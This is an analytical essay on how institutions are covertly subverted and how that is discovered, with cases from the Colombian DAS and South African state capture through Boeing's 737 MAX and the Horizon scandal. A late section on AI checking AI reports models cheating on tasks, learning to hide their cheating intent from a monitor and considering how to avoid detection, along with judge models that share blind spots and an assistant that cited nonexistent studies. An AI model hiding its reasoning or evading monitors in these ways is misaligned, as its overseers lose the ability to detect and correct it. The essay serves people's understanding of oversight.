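The DAS was an intelligence service that reported directly to Colombia's president. It also provided bodyguards for threatened politicians, journalists and trade unionists. Jorge Noguera ran it from August 2002 to October 2005 and gave information to the AUC, a federation of right-wing paramilitaries that financed itself largely through cocaine. In 2004 gunmen murdered the sociologist Alfredo Correa de Andreis, whom DAS agents had earlier helped jail on a false charge of being a guerrilla.

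Noguera resigned amid reports of a plan to sell intelligence to the paramilitaries, and President Álvaro Uribe made him consul in Milan. Rafael García, the former head of the agency's computer department, gave a fuller account in 2006 while in jail for deleting traffickers' records. He had a motive to blame his superiors, but former paramilitaries supported parts of his account. In 2011 the Supreme Court sentenced Noguera to 25 years for working with the paramilitaries and for his part in Correa's murder.

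Removing the director did not reform the agency. In 2009 the magazine *Semana* revealed that the DAS had been spying illegally on opposition politicians, journalists and Supreme Court judges while the court was investigating the then president's allies. President Juan Manuel Santos dissolved the DAS in October 2011, five years after García's disclosures.

The court's wider inquiry, known as "parapolitics", concerned members of Congress who had made pacts with the AUC in return for votes. Some had signed a secret agreement with its commanders in 2001. By 2005 paramilitary leaders were publicly boasting that about a third of Congress were their friends, and researchers had found districts with implausible election results. Investigators made a breakthrough in 2006 when they seized a computer from a commander's aide. The Supreme Court eventually convicted about sixty current or former members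 of Congress.

| Case | First act | Discovery, and who exposed it | End of control | Hidden period | Removal period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutiérrez Rebollo | Unknown, in an earlier post | February 1997, a tip to the authorities | February 1997 | 59 days as drug chief, probably years in all | Days |
| García Luna | 2001 | November 2018, a trafficker in a New York court | 2012, end of the government's term | 17 years | None, since he had already left |
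| Samper's campaign | 1994 | June 1994, leaked recordings | August 1998, end of his term | Weeks | 4 years |
| Noguera and the DAS | 2002 or 2003 | 2006, a jailed former official | 2005 (Noguera), 2011 (the agency) | 3 to 4 years | 5 years for the agency |
| Paramilitaries and Congress | 2001 or earlier | 2006, a seized computer | From 2006, as the court jailed members | About 5 years or more | Several years |

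### The 2025 reports about guerrillas

In November 2025 the Colombian television programme *Noticias Caracol* reported on files from the computers and phones of Alexander Díaz, known as Calarcá, who leads a faction of former FARC guerrillas who rejected or abandoned the 2016 peace agreement. The files suggested that the group had been in contact with an army general, Juan Miguel Huertas, and with Wilmar Mejía, an official of the intelligence directorate that replaced the DAS. The contacts allegedly involved warnings about military operations and a plan to set up a security company so that guerrillas could travel armed. Both men denied the allegations, and President Gustavo Petro called the reports false.

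Soldiers had seized the devices at a checkpoint in July 2024, 16 months before the public heard of them. If the allegations are true, much of the delay came after the state already had the evidence. The guerrillas who wrote the messages may have exaggerated their connections to officials to impress their commanders. No court had convicted either man by the end of 2025, so the case does not yet show how long any infiltration stayed hidden.

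### How far to trust traffickers who testify

Cooperating traffickers can describe bribes that few people besides the payer and the recipient saw. They also gain a great deal by talking. In American federal courts, only prosecutors can ask a judge to go below a mandatory minimum sentence in return for a witness's help, and they usually do so after the witness has testified. Some witnesses also obtain protection and residence for their families. A trafficker caught lying can lose all this, which discourages lies that prosecutors can check but does little to discourage a false story about an unrecorded meeting fifteen years earlier.

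Several such witnesses are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose a trafficker would falsely name an innocent minister one time in three. Five traffickers who had never heard each other's stories would all do so about once in 240 cases, but five repeating the same rumour would do so about once in three. García Luna's accusers fall between these extremes. They included men from both the Sinaloa and Beltrán Leyva sides, which had been at war since 2008 and were unlikely to have plotted together. But Hernández's book had been in print for more than twelve years when they took the stand, and many of them had reason to hate the head of the federal police.

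The best check on a trafficker's testimony is a detail the witness could not have invented, such as the apartment in the Gutiérrez Rebollo case or the cheques in Cali. Without such a detail, the testimony can remove honest officials as well as corrupt ones, which a cartel would welcome. Testimony from protected witnesses put both Ramírez and Herrera in prison while García Luna was still running the federal police.

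## State capture in South Africa, carried out through lawful appointments

In South Africa, a business family gained influence over ministries and state companies largely because President Jacob Zuma used his lawful powers to appoint and dismiss people, whereas García Luna had to break the law to help the Sinaloa cartel. South Africans call this state capture, a term economists first applied to the former communist countries.

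### What the 1999 survey asked

Hellman and colleagues based their 2000 paper on face-to-face interviews with managers and owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. To measure petty bribery, interviewers asked what share of annual revenue "firms like yours" typically paid to officials. To measure capture, they asked how much six practices had affected the respondent's business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal verdicts and commercial verdicts; the mishandling of central bank funds; and illicit donations to political parties. They also asked whether the firm itself had paid officials to influence the content of laws or regulations. The paper called firms that had done so captor firms.

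In the eleven countries classed as high-capture, more than a quarter of firms reported that capture significantly affected their business. The low-capture group included Hungary and Estonia, which had reformed most, but also Belarus and Uzbekistan, which had reformed least. In those last two countries, the state was so much stronger than private business that firms had little chance of capturing it.

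*State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, reports that captor firms in the high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms there. Yet business as a whole grew less than half as fast as in the low-capture countries. These are correlations, and firms already growing fast may have had more money for bribes. The measure of how widespread capture was also depends on managers' guesses about what other firms were paying for. But unlike a count of court cases, a survey can pick up capture that nobody has exposed, although it can't show when the capture began.

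The survey treated capture as firms paying to get the rules they wanted. In South Africa, much of the evidence concerns who held office. Hellman and Kaufmann declined to judge the South African case but noted that capture often works through state-owned companies.

### Ministries and state companies

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta came from India and built a business in South Africa, first in computers and later in mining and media. They knew Zuma before he became president in 2009, and his son Duduzane was their business partner.

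The earliest act that can be dated with some confidence came in 2010. Themba Maseko, the government's chief spokesman, later testified that Zuma had phoned to ask him to help the Gupta family. Ajay Gupta then demanded government advertising for the family's new newspaper, *The New Age*. Maseko refused, and within months the government had moved him to another job.

In October 2010, Zuma replaced Barbara Hogan, the minister responsible for state companies. She had resisted his choice of chief executive for Transnet, the rail and ports company. Her successor, Malusi Gigaba, replaced most of Transnet's board. In December, *The New Age* reported that Brian Molefe would be Transnet's next chief executive, and he took the job in February 2011. In 2014, Transnet ordered 1,064 locomotives for about R54 billion, roughly R16 billion more than its earlier estimate. One of the manufacturers had agreed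 to pay about a fifth of the value of its contract to a company linked to an associate of the Guptas.

Much the same happened at Eskom, the state electricity company. A new board, appointed in December 2014, suspended four senior executives three months later, and Molefe moved from Transnet to run the company. In September 2015 Zuma made Mosebenzi Zwane, a little-known provincial politician, minister of mineral resources. Zwane flew to Switzerland while Tegeta, a Gupta company, was trying to buy the Optimum coal mine from Glencore, a Swiss-based mining group. In April 2016 Tegeta's banks refused to lend it the R600 million it still needed to buy the mine. That evening an Eskom committee approved paying Tegeta R659 million in advance for coal.

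The family tried to gain control of the Treasury but failed. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, said that in October 2015 one of the brothers had offered him the post of finance minister and R600 million, and that he had refused. In December Zuma replaced the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, with Des van Rooyen, an obscure member of parliament. The rand fell sharply, and four days later Zuma gave the post to Pravin Gordhan, who had held it before.

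### The revenue service and Bain

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) was one of the country's most respected institutions when Zuma appointed Tom Moyane to run it in September 2014. Vittorio Massone, who led the South African office of the American consulting firm Bain, had been meeting Zuma since 2012. Bain had also helped Moyane prepare for the job before he was appointed. SARS then hired Bain to review its structure, under a contract that grew from R2.6 million to R164 million.

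Moyane's restructuring displaced about 200 managers and broke up the unit that dealt with the largest taxpayers. Robert Nugent, a retired judge who led an inquiry in 2018, found a massive failure of integrity and governance. In 2017–18 revenue fell nearly R50 billion short of the budget forecast, though a weak economy accounts for part of that. The Zondo Commission later found that Bain and Zuma had colluded. Bain repaid its fees and admitted mistakes, but denied knowingly supporting state capture.

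False press reports also helped Moyane force out senior officials. From October 2014 the *Sunday Times*, a Johannesburg newspaper, reported that an illegal "rogue unit" inside SARS had been spying on people. The officials had nothing to do with any such plot, and the paper admitted in 2016 that it had got the story wrong.

### How the capture came to light

In 2011 the three heads of the intelligence services began looking into the Guptas' influence over government appointments. Their minister stopped the inquiry, and all three heads left their posts. That year Fikile Mbalula, the sports minister, told the executive committee of the ruling African National Congress (ANC) that one of the Guptas had known about his promotion to the cabinet before Zuma told him.

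Newspapers reported on the family's influence from about the same time. In April 2013 a plane carrying guests to a Gupta wedding landed at a military air base outside Pretoria, and the landing made national news. Journalists could show that the family was close to the president, but they had little proof that it was choosing ministers until Jonas publicly described the offer he had received in March 2016.

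Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector, then investigated. Her office is an independent watchdog that can demand documents, and the Constitutional Court had just ruled that officials must follow its remedies unless a court sets them aside. Phone records in her October 2016 report, *State of Capture*, placed van Rooyen near the Guptas' home at least seven times before his appointment. They also placed Molefe there 19 times in about three months, while Eskom was dealing with the mine that Tegeta wanted to buy. Madonsela did not have the time or money to finish the investigation, so she ordered Zuma to appoint a commission of inquiry under a judge chosen by the chief justice. Zuma fought the order in court for more than a year and lost.

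In May 2017 journalists began publishing emails from a trove of well over 100,000 that whistleblowers had copied from a Gupta company's server. The emails connected contracts to payments abroad, which phone records could not do. That December the ANC elected Cyril Ramaphosa as its leader over Zuma's preferred candidate, and in February 2018 it forced Zuma to resign as president. The commission, led by then deputy chief justice Raymond Zondo, heard its first witness in August 2018, six months after Zuma left office, and published its findings in 2022.

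| | Ministries and state companies | Revenue service |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 2010 | September 2014 |
| First warning | 2011, the intelligence chiefs' inquiry | By early 2016, when Gordhan told Moyane to halt the restructuring |
| Discovery | October 2016, Madonsela's report | Mid-2018, Nugent's inquiry |
| Removal | February 2018, Zuma's resignation | March 2018, Moyane's suspension |
| Hidden period | About 6 years | Nearly 4 years |
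| Removal period | 1 year 4 months | None, since he had already lost control |

The date on which the capture of the ministries was discovered is debatable, but 2016 seems better than 2011. In 2011 the ANC's executive committee had heard only Mbalula's story about one appointment. It had the power to act on that story, since it had forced the previous president, Thabo Mbeki, out of office in 2008. If the story counts as discovery, the capture stayed hidden for about a year and was then an open secret for more than six. By November 2016 the committee also had Madonsela's evidence, and it still declined to remove Zuma.

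### What it cost and who has answered for it

The Zondo Commission estimated that the state had spent about R57 billion (roughly $3 billion) on contracts tainted by capture, nearly all of it at Transnet and Eskom, and that at least R15 billion had gone to the Guptas' businesses. Ramaphosa has put the cost above R500 billion, and one journalist's estimate reached R1.5 trillion. The R57 billion overstates the direct loss in one respect, since Transnet did receive some locomotives for its money, but it leaves out damage outside those contracts, such as uncollected tax and power cuts. The larger figures are meant to include such damage, but it cannot be separated from the effects of ordinary mismanagement.

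The government told Reuters that the state had recovered more than R16 billion by the end of 2025 (*Has organised crime penetrated South Africa's police and justice system?*, 2026). Convictions have been rare. In October 2026 a Johannesburg court convicted two directors and three Gupta-linked companies of fraud and money laundering involving R107.5 million from trusts meant to pay for cleaning up mines. Tegeta had gained control of the trusts when it bought the mines. The court acquitted a mining ministry official (Nemakonde, *Two directors, Gupta-linked companies convicted of R107.5m fraud, money laundering*, 2026). The judge has postponed sentencing to April 2027 (The Citizen, *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing*, 2026).

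Prosecutors brought the Transnet case in 2022 against Molefe, other former executives and their advisers, but it has not reached trial. In November 2026 a judge refused to strike it off the court's roll for delay and told the state to make 49 terabytes of evidence searchable for the defence. Prosecutors told the court that the accused had asked for 22 postponements and the state for five (The Rio Times' *Transnet Fraud Case Survives Delay Bid* (2026)).

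The specialised prosecutors' first state capture trial, over a R24.9 million feasibility study for a dairy project, ended in acquittals. An appeal court overturned them in June 2025, and The Citizen's *Nulane corruption case revived* reports that a pre-trial hearing is due in January 2027. South Africa failed to extradite Atul and Rajesh Gupta from the United Arab Emirates in the same case.

Zuma went to prison in 2021 for refusing to testify to the Zondo Commission. No court has tried him over his dealings with the Guptas. His corruption trial, due to start in February 2027, concerns an arms deal from the 1990s.

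### Why it was hard to name

South Africa's constitution lets the president appoint and dismiss ministers without giving reasons. New ministers often want new boards, new boards often want new chief executives, and a new head of a tax agency may well hire consultants. Each step has an ordinary explanation, and most officials saw only one step. When Hogan lost her job, she could not know that a newspaper owned by the Guptas would soon report who the next head of Transnet would be.

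The evidence therefore lay in a pattern that is hard to explain innocently. People outside the government knew about appointments before they happened. Officials who refused the Gupta family's requests lost their posts, and the companies they had overseen went on to do business with the family. A single instance of either could be gossip or coincidence, and Zuma had appointed the people who might have collected several. The intelligence minister stopped the 2011 inquiry, and in October 2016 prosecutors charged Gordhan with fraud, then dropped the charge within three weeks.

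Zuma also appointed Madonsela, the Public Protector. Unlike the ministers, she had a single seven-year term and he could not dismiss her, because removing a Public Protector takes a two-thirds vote in parliament. The rules for removal seem to have mattered more than who made the appointment, though a watchdog with that protection may still fail to act.

### Is "state capture" only a partisan name for patronage?

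Zuma's supporters said that his opponents in the ANC and in white-owned business had invented state capture to get rid of him. Bell Pottinger, a British public relations firm working for the Guptas, promoted a similar message about "white monopoly capital" until the scandal destroyed the firm in 2017. This argument served the Guptas' interests, but it could still be right. The ANC had long had a policy of placing loyal members in state posts, and Ramaphosa chaired the committee that did it for much of Zuma's presidency. If every government rewards its friends, "capture" may just be what critics call patronage when they oppose the people who benefit.

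Hellman and colleagues defined state capture as buying the content of laws. The Guptas mostly wanted contracts, so by that definition much of what happened was procurement corruption rather than state capture. But whoever chooses the minister and the board can get favourable decisions without changing any law. *State Capture and Inequality* (2021) covers this by defining capture as narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions that make public policy.

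These events also don't fit patronage, in which a patron decides who gets jobs and gives them out to keep his followers loyal. In the cases of Jonas and Mbalula, a private family apparently knew or decided first. Hogan, Nene and Gordhan were all longstanding ANC figures, so removing them did not reward the party. This reply is strong for Transnet, Eskom and the Treasury. It is much weaker for the many other appointments of the Zuma years, where no outsider seems to have had a say, and calling all of those capture does turn the term into a partisan label.

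### The Madlanga Commission on the police

Ramaphosa's government now faces allegations that criminals have infiltrated the police. On 6 July 2025 Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, the police commissioner of KwaZulu-Natal province, accused Senzo Mchunu, then the police minister, of colluding with a criminal syndicate. Mchunu had disbanded a task team that investigated political killings, allegedly to protect members of the syndicate. Ministers may reorganise police units, so this too was lawful, though its purpose is disputed. Mchunu denies wrongdoing and says he acted for structural, budgetary and human rights reasons.

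Ramaphosa put Mchunu on leave and appointed a commission under Mbuyiseli Madlanga, a retired Constitutional Court judge. Much of the evidence concerns Vusimuzi "Cat" Matlala, a businessman whose company won a R228 million police health contract in June 2024. Messages from his phones linked him to senior officers, one of whom allegedly passed him information about investigations. Another officer admitted that Matlala had paid R70,000 into the officer's son's account, but said it was a loan he had repaid. Matlala denies wrongdoing.

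In September 2026, after 110 witnesses, Madlanga said there were indications of serious criminality inside the justice system, which he attributed to infiltration and undue influence by criminals (Daily Maverick's *Madlanga Commission anniversary* (2026)). He stressed that this assessment was provisional. Gunmen had killed one witness, Marius van der Merwe, in December 2025. The final report is due on 25 January 2027.

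Other evidence is a reason for caution about the allegations. The head of police intelligence alleged that close to 80% of the police in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, were implicated in organised crime. Chad Thomas, an organised crime investigator, said in Mail & Guardian's *A look behind the rot in policing* (2026) that he doubted most officers were corrupt. A parliamentary committee's draft report found no evidence linking Mchunu to Matlala, according to Briefly News' *No further extensions* (2026). This leaves open whether Mchunu disbanded the task team to help someone else.

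The authorities have moved much faster than they did after the Zondo Commission, perhaps partly because a case about one health contract is easier to prosecute than one about the purchase of 1,064 locomotives. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported that by July 2026, a year after Mkhwanazi spoke out, 13 police officers faced criminal charges. Those charged included the national commissioner, Fannie Masemola, though only for breaking public finance rules. Five months earlier he had been co-leading the task team set up to investigate the officers whom the commission had named.

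## Delegated oversight: capture without a conspirator

The Guptas needed a president who would use his powers for them, but an institution can also come to serve other people's interests without anyone planning it, when its staff depend on the people they are supposed to check. An inspector may have no data except what the company sends him, or may not understand the technology well enough to question the company's engineers. Some agencies let a company's own staff or software do part of the inspection. Governments usually have a sensible reason to delegate oversight this way, since they can rarely hire as many specialists as an industry can.

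In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the major American investment banks use their own models to calculate their net capital, the cushion a firm must hold against losses. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) says that this let the banks borrow more, and that the SEC hardly used the supervisory powers it received in exchange. If the models understated the risk, the SEC was relying on the same wrong numbers as the banks, without anyone having to deceive it.

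### Stigler, Kwak and the demand for proof

Economists first explained regulators' failures by self-interest. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. The state can compel people, which no firm can do. An industry that wins a cash subsidy must share it with every newcomer, so it would rather the state kept newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to bother finding out.

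Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, and where the railways' average haul was long enough that trucks posed little threat. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

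Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They ask for three things before anyone uses the word: a defensible account of what the public interest was, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. An 1892 letter that scholars have long quoted as evidence of capture fails this test. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would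 come to see things as the railways did. The letter shows only what one interested man expected. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the best American candidate for capture, but even there they find the proof of the industry's intent incomplete.

They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new agency, from weak capture, which makes regulation worse but still better than none. They suspect weak capture is common.

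Kwak argues that regulators can be captured without bribes or promises of a job, because they trust people they see as belonging to their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. He calls this "cultural capture". In 2010, when staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, an executive mistook another visitor for one of them. The visitor, who worked for the agency that regulated the bank, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that such loyalties decided a policy, since regulators always have plausible reasons for what they do. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) repeats the concession.

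Carpenter and Moss's rule protects agencies from accusations based on thin evidence. They admit that it may miss some real capture. It also excludes by definition any case in which the industry meant no harm, though a checker who depends on the people he checks can fail even when they mean no harm.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' engineers to check aircraft designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers itself and deal with them directly, although the companies paid them. In 2005 it adopted rules that let approved companies choose and manage them, and Boeing gained this status in 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked under this arrangement, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people.

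Delegating the work seemed reasonable. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing it in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American passenger airlines had also gone nine years without a fatal accident, from 2009 to 2018.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could set the software off repeatedly.

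The FAA knew little about this change, partly because it was handing over more of the work. It delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing employees raised doubts among themselves, but these did not reach the FAA. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger the system. In a company survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

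Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, believing MCAS was still the weaker version. That November he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, but Boeing had admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

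There was some deceit in this case, but no plan to build a dangerous aircraft. Misleading the FAA took little effort because it had almost nobody of its own looking at the same software.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. The FAA's engineers learned only after the crash how far Boeing had changed the system. In December the agency estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

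Congress had widened the delegation of certification work in a law signed 24 days before the first crash. In December 2020 it tightened the rules by requiring the FAA to approve the companies' representatives individually. The FAA still delegates, and in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches under contracts that made them liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded payment. It could also prosecute, because private bodies in England and Wales can bring criminal cases. The Post Office was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and its main evidence was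 Horizon's records.

Until April 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could not easily produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave the courts evidence that the system was sound.

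Warnings appeared from the start. During the 1999 trial some branch accounts would not balance, and the Post Office delayed its acceptance of the system. In 2003 Jason Coyne, an independent expert in a dispute over a branch in Lancashire, concluded that the branch's equipment was clearly defective. The Post Office settled that case and went on prosecuting. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. The following year Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal paper defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court and might have to halt its prosecutions.

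The Post Office eventually hired outside investigators, Second Sight, who reported in July 2013 that faults had affected 76 branches. That month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not tell the people already convicted, and in 2015 it ended Second Sight's contract. By then courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

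Alan Bates, a subpostmaster who had lost his branch in Wales in 2003, organised the others. In December 2019, after 555 of them had sued, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest.

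Many Post Office managers probably trusted Horizon during its first decade. New accounting software might well have exposed thefts that paper records had missed, so a rise in accusations would have looked like success. That excuse is much weaker after Ismay's paper and no longer holds after Clarke's advice.

### Why nobody found out sooner

The four dates used for moles have to change here, because a case without a subverter has no first hostile act. The nearest equivalent is when the institution began to rely on something false.

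| | 737 MAX | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First reliance on something false | March 2016, on MCAS as originally designed | 1999 |
| First recorded warning | 2012, inside Boeing | 1999 |
| Discovery | November 2018 | December 2019, or July 2013 by the Post Office's own lawyers |
| End of reliance | March 2019 | By 2015 for prosecutions, 2024 for most convictions |
| Hidden period | 2 years 8 months | 20 years, or 14 to the lawyers' advice |

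Investigators caught Ames through his bank deposits and Hanssen through material from a Russian source. Neither kind of evidence exists when there is no paid agent and no foreign service with a file on him. An insider can still speak up, as the former Fujitsu engineer Richard Roll did on television in 2015, but only if he realises that something is wrong, whereas a spy's handler always knows about the spying. Otherwise the problem is discovered only when people cannot explain away a failure or when victims refuse to give up.

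How long a fault stays hidden depends on how often it causes failures and on the chance that someone recognises each one. MCAS failed rarely, but an air crash brings in investigators from several countries. Courts mistook Horizon's constant failures for theft. The Post Office secured about 47 convictions a year. If only half were wrongful, and each wrongful conviction had even a 1% chance of exposing the fault, the average wait would have been a little over four years. Exposure took at least three times as long, so the chance per case was probably well below 1%.

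### AI systems that check AI systems

AI developers now delegate oversight of AI to AI models, mostly because people cannot read millions of transcripts. One model may grade another's answers, or monitor another's actions and raise an alarm. A model may also summarise the results for the managers who decide whether to release the system.

Such a checker is least useful when it shares the blind spots of the model it checks. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong. An independent checker that misses one error in ten will catch 36 and miss 4. A checker trained on much the same data as the model might be blind to half of the errors and miss one in ten of the rest, so it would catch 18 and miss 22. If it replaced the independent checker, overseers would see half as many errors and may conclude that the model had improved, although more than five times as many were getting past them.

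There is evidence that models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

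A weaker model can still be a valuable monitor of a stronger one, at least until training teaches the stronger one to satisfy the monitor. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating on programming tasks by a more capable model. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it kept cheating and learned not to write down its intention.

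Anthropic has delegated more than grading to its models. In February 2026 it disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested that same model and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own abilities this way. Models also run many of the company's behavioural audits, with one provoking the system under test and another scoring the transcript. Anthropic's staff read some of the transcripts, and the company published these facts itself, which Boeing did not do with MCAS. Still, outsiders know about the arrangement only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

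Government agencies have less insight into the models than the laboratories do. The CIA's planned AI co-workers could end up checking drafts that they had helped to write. Graves argues that the officers who check such systems should work for the agency, not the vendor, and should recheck a model regularly after approving it. She cites a case in which Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task. Output from a tool that partly translates the model's internal activity into words suggested that the model was considering how to avoid detection. A review of its answers alone would probably have missed this.

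In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that summarises documents for people who review medicines. The following month employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies. They caught this because they could look the studies up. An official who receives only the final summary usually can't do that, and neither can a second model that has read no more than the first.

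None of these failures requires a deliberate hidden loyalty in the model, though one would make them harder to find.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from single institutions to whole societies. States, firms and cultures have always needed people to work, fight, buy and think. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to give them some attention, even if its leaders would rather not. If AI systems take over that work, the paper argues, institutions could stop needing people without anyone deciding that they should.

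The losses could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers would have more money to influence politics, and AI-written culture could make further handovers to AI seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues think the losses could become irreversible, even if no AI system seized power and AI capabilities never jumped suddenly.

Tom Davidson disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He guesses that catastrophes of this kind are ten times less likely than ones caused by misaligned AI or by a small group using AI to concentrate power. He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since an aligned system might be less selfish and more competent than the people it replaced. He suggests that society could respond to these problems as they appeared, whereas the signs of an AI takeover or a coup might come too late.

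Other critics ask who would lose control, and how. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that shareholders understand little of what their companies do but still collect the profits, and asked what would stop this when AI ran the companies. If each AI system served its owner faithfully, the likelier danger would be a few very powerful owners. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might not solve collective problems such as an arms race. He was not certain, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

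Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. In the scenario, feedback only makes matters worse, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course.

Bates and the other subpostmasters in the Horizon case organised and won, but only 16 years after he lost his branch. They had an advantage that victims of an AI system's errors may lack, because each of them knew they had not stolen the money. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan or a benefit and a second system approves the refusal, that person may not know there is anything to contest. Davidson's hope that society will respond in time is therefore more plausible for harms that people can recognise for themselves.

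## What brought hidden subversion to light

Few kinds of subversion have victims who know something is wrong, as the subpostmasters did. Moles, bought police chiefs and captured ministries have come to light in seven main ways. Each depended on a trace or witness that the subverter could not control.

### Seven exposure routes

A subverter's greatest danger is often his own sponsor, because someone there knows about him. A defector, or a source who stays in place, can name the subverter or give enough detail to identify him, but only if someone on the sponsor's side has a reason to talk. A cautious sponsor limits what any one person can reveal, as the HVA did by keeping its officers ignorant of each other's agents.

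An opened archive or a broken code can reveal hidden agents through their sponsor's own records. The sponsor must have kept those records and then lost control of them, usually because of a collapse, a theft or a mistake. Records can also expose an agent who stopped spying decades ago, whom surveillance could no longer catch.

An insider who talks may be a colleague, a relative or an accomplice. John Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, as Taylor and Snow (1997) note in *Cold War Spies*, a study of Americans charged with espionage. Such a report helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. Hanssen's brother-in-law also reported him, but the supervisor he told did nothing.

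A money trail exists only if the sponsor pays the subverter in a form that banks or neighbours can see. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, left none. Investigators also need legal access to the records and a reason to ask for them.

A court, an inquiry or a newspaper can publish what people inside the institution suppress, provided the subverter cannot close it down or dismiss its staff. People also find subversion by chance while looking for something else, as when police searching a London house found Abujihaad's battle-group plan. Such a find exposes the subversion only if the finder is curious enough to pursue an oddity and able to trace it.

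Routine monitoring means the checks an institution runs all the time, such as audits, polygraphs, access logs and surveillance of foreign embassies. It works when subversion looks different from ordinary work and the subverter can neither see nor influence the check.

### The cases sorted by route

The table sorts 21 dated cases, from Ames to Horizon, by the evidence that led to discovery. It leaves out the Italian councils, which number in the hundreds, and spies known only from brief reports.

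| Route | Cases | Count | Hidden periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector or source on the other side | Hanssen, Gast, Kuron, Krase, García Luna | 5 | 9 to 21 years |
| Opened archive, seized records or broken code | Guillaume, Rupp, Kurras, paramilitaries in Colombia's Congress | 4 | About 5 to 54 years |
| Insider or acquaintance who talked | Philby, Montes, Noguera and the DAS | 3 | 3 to 22 years |
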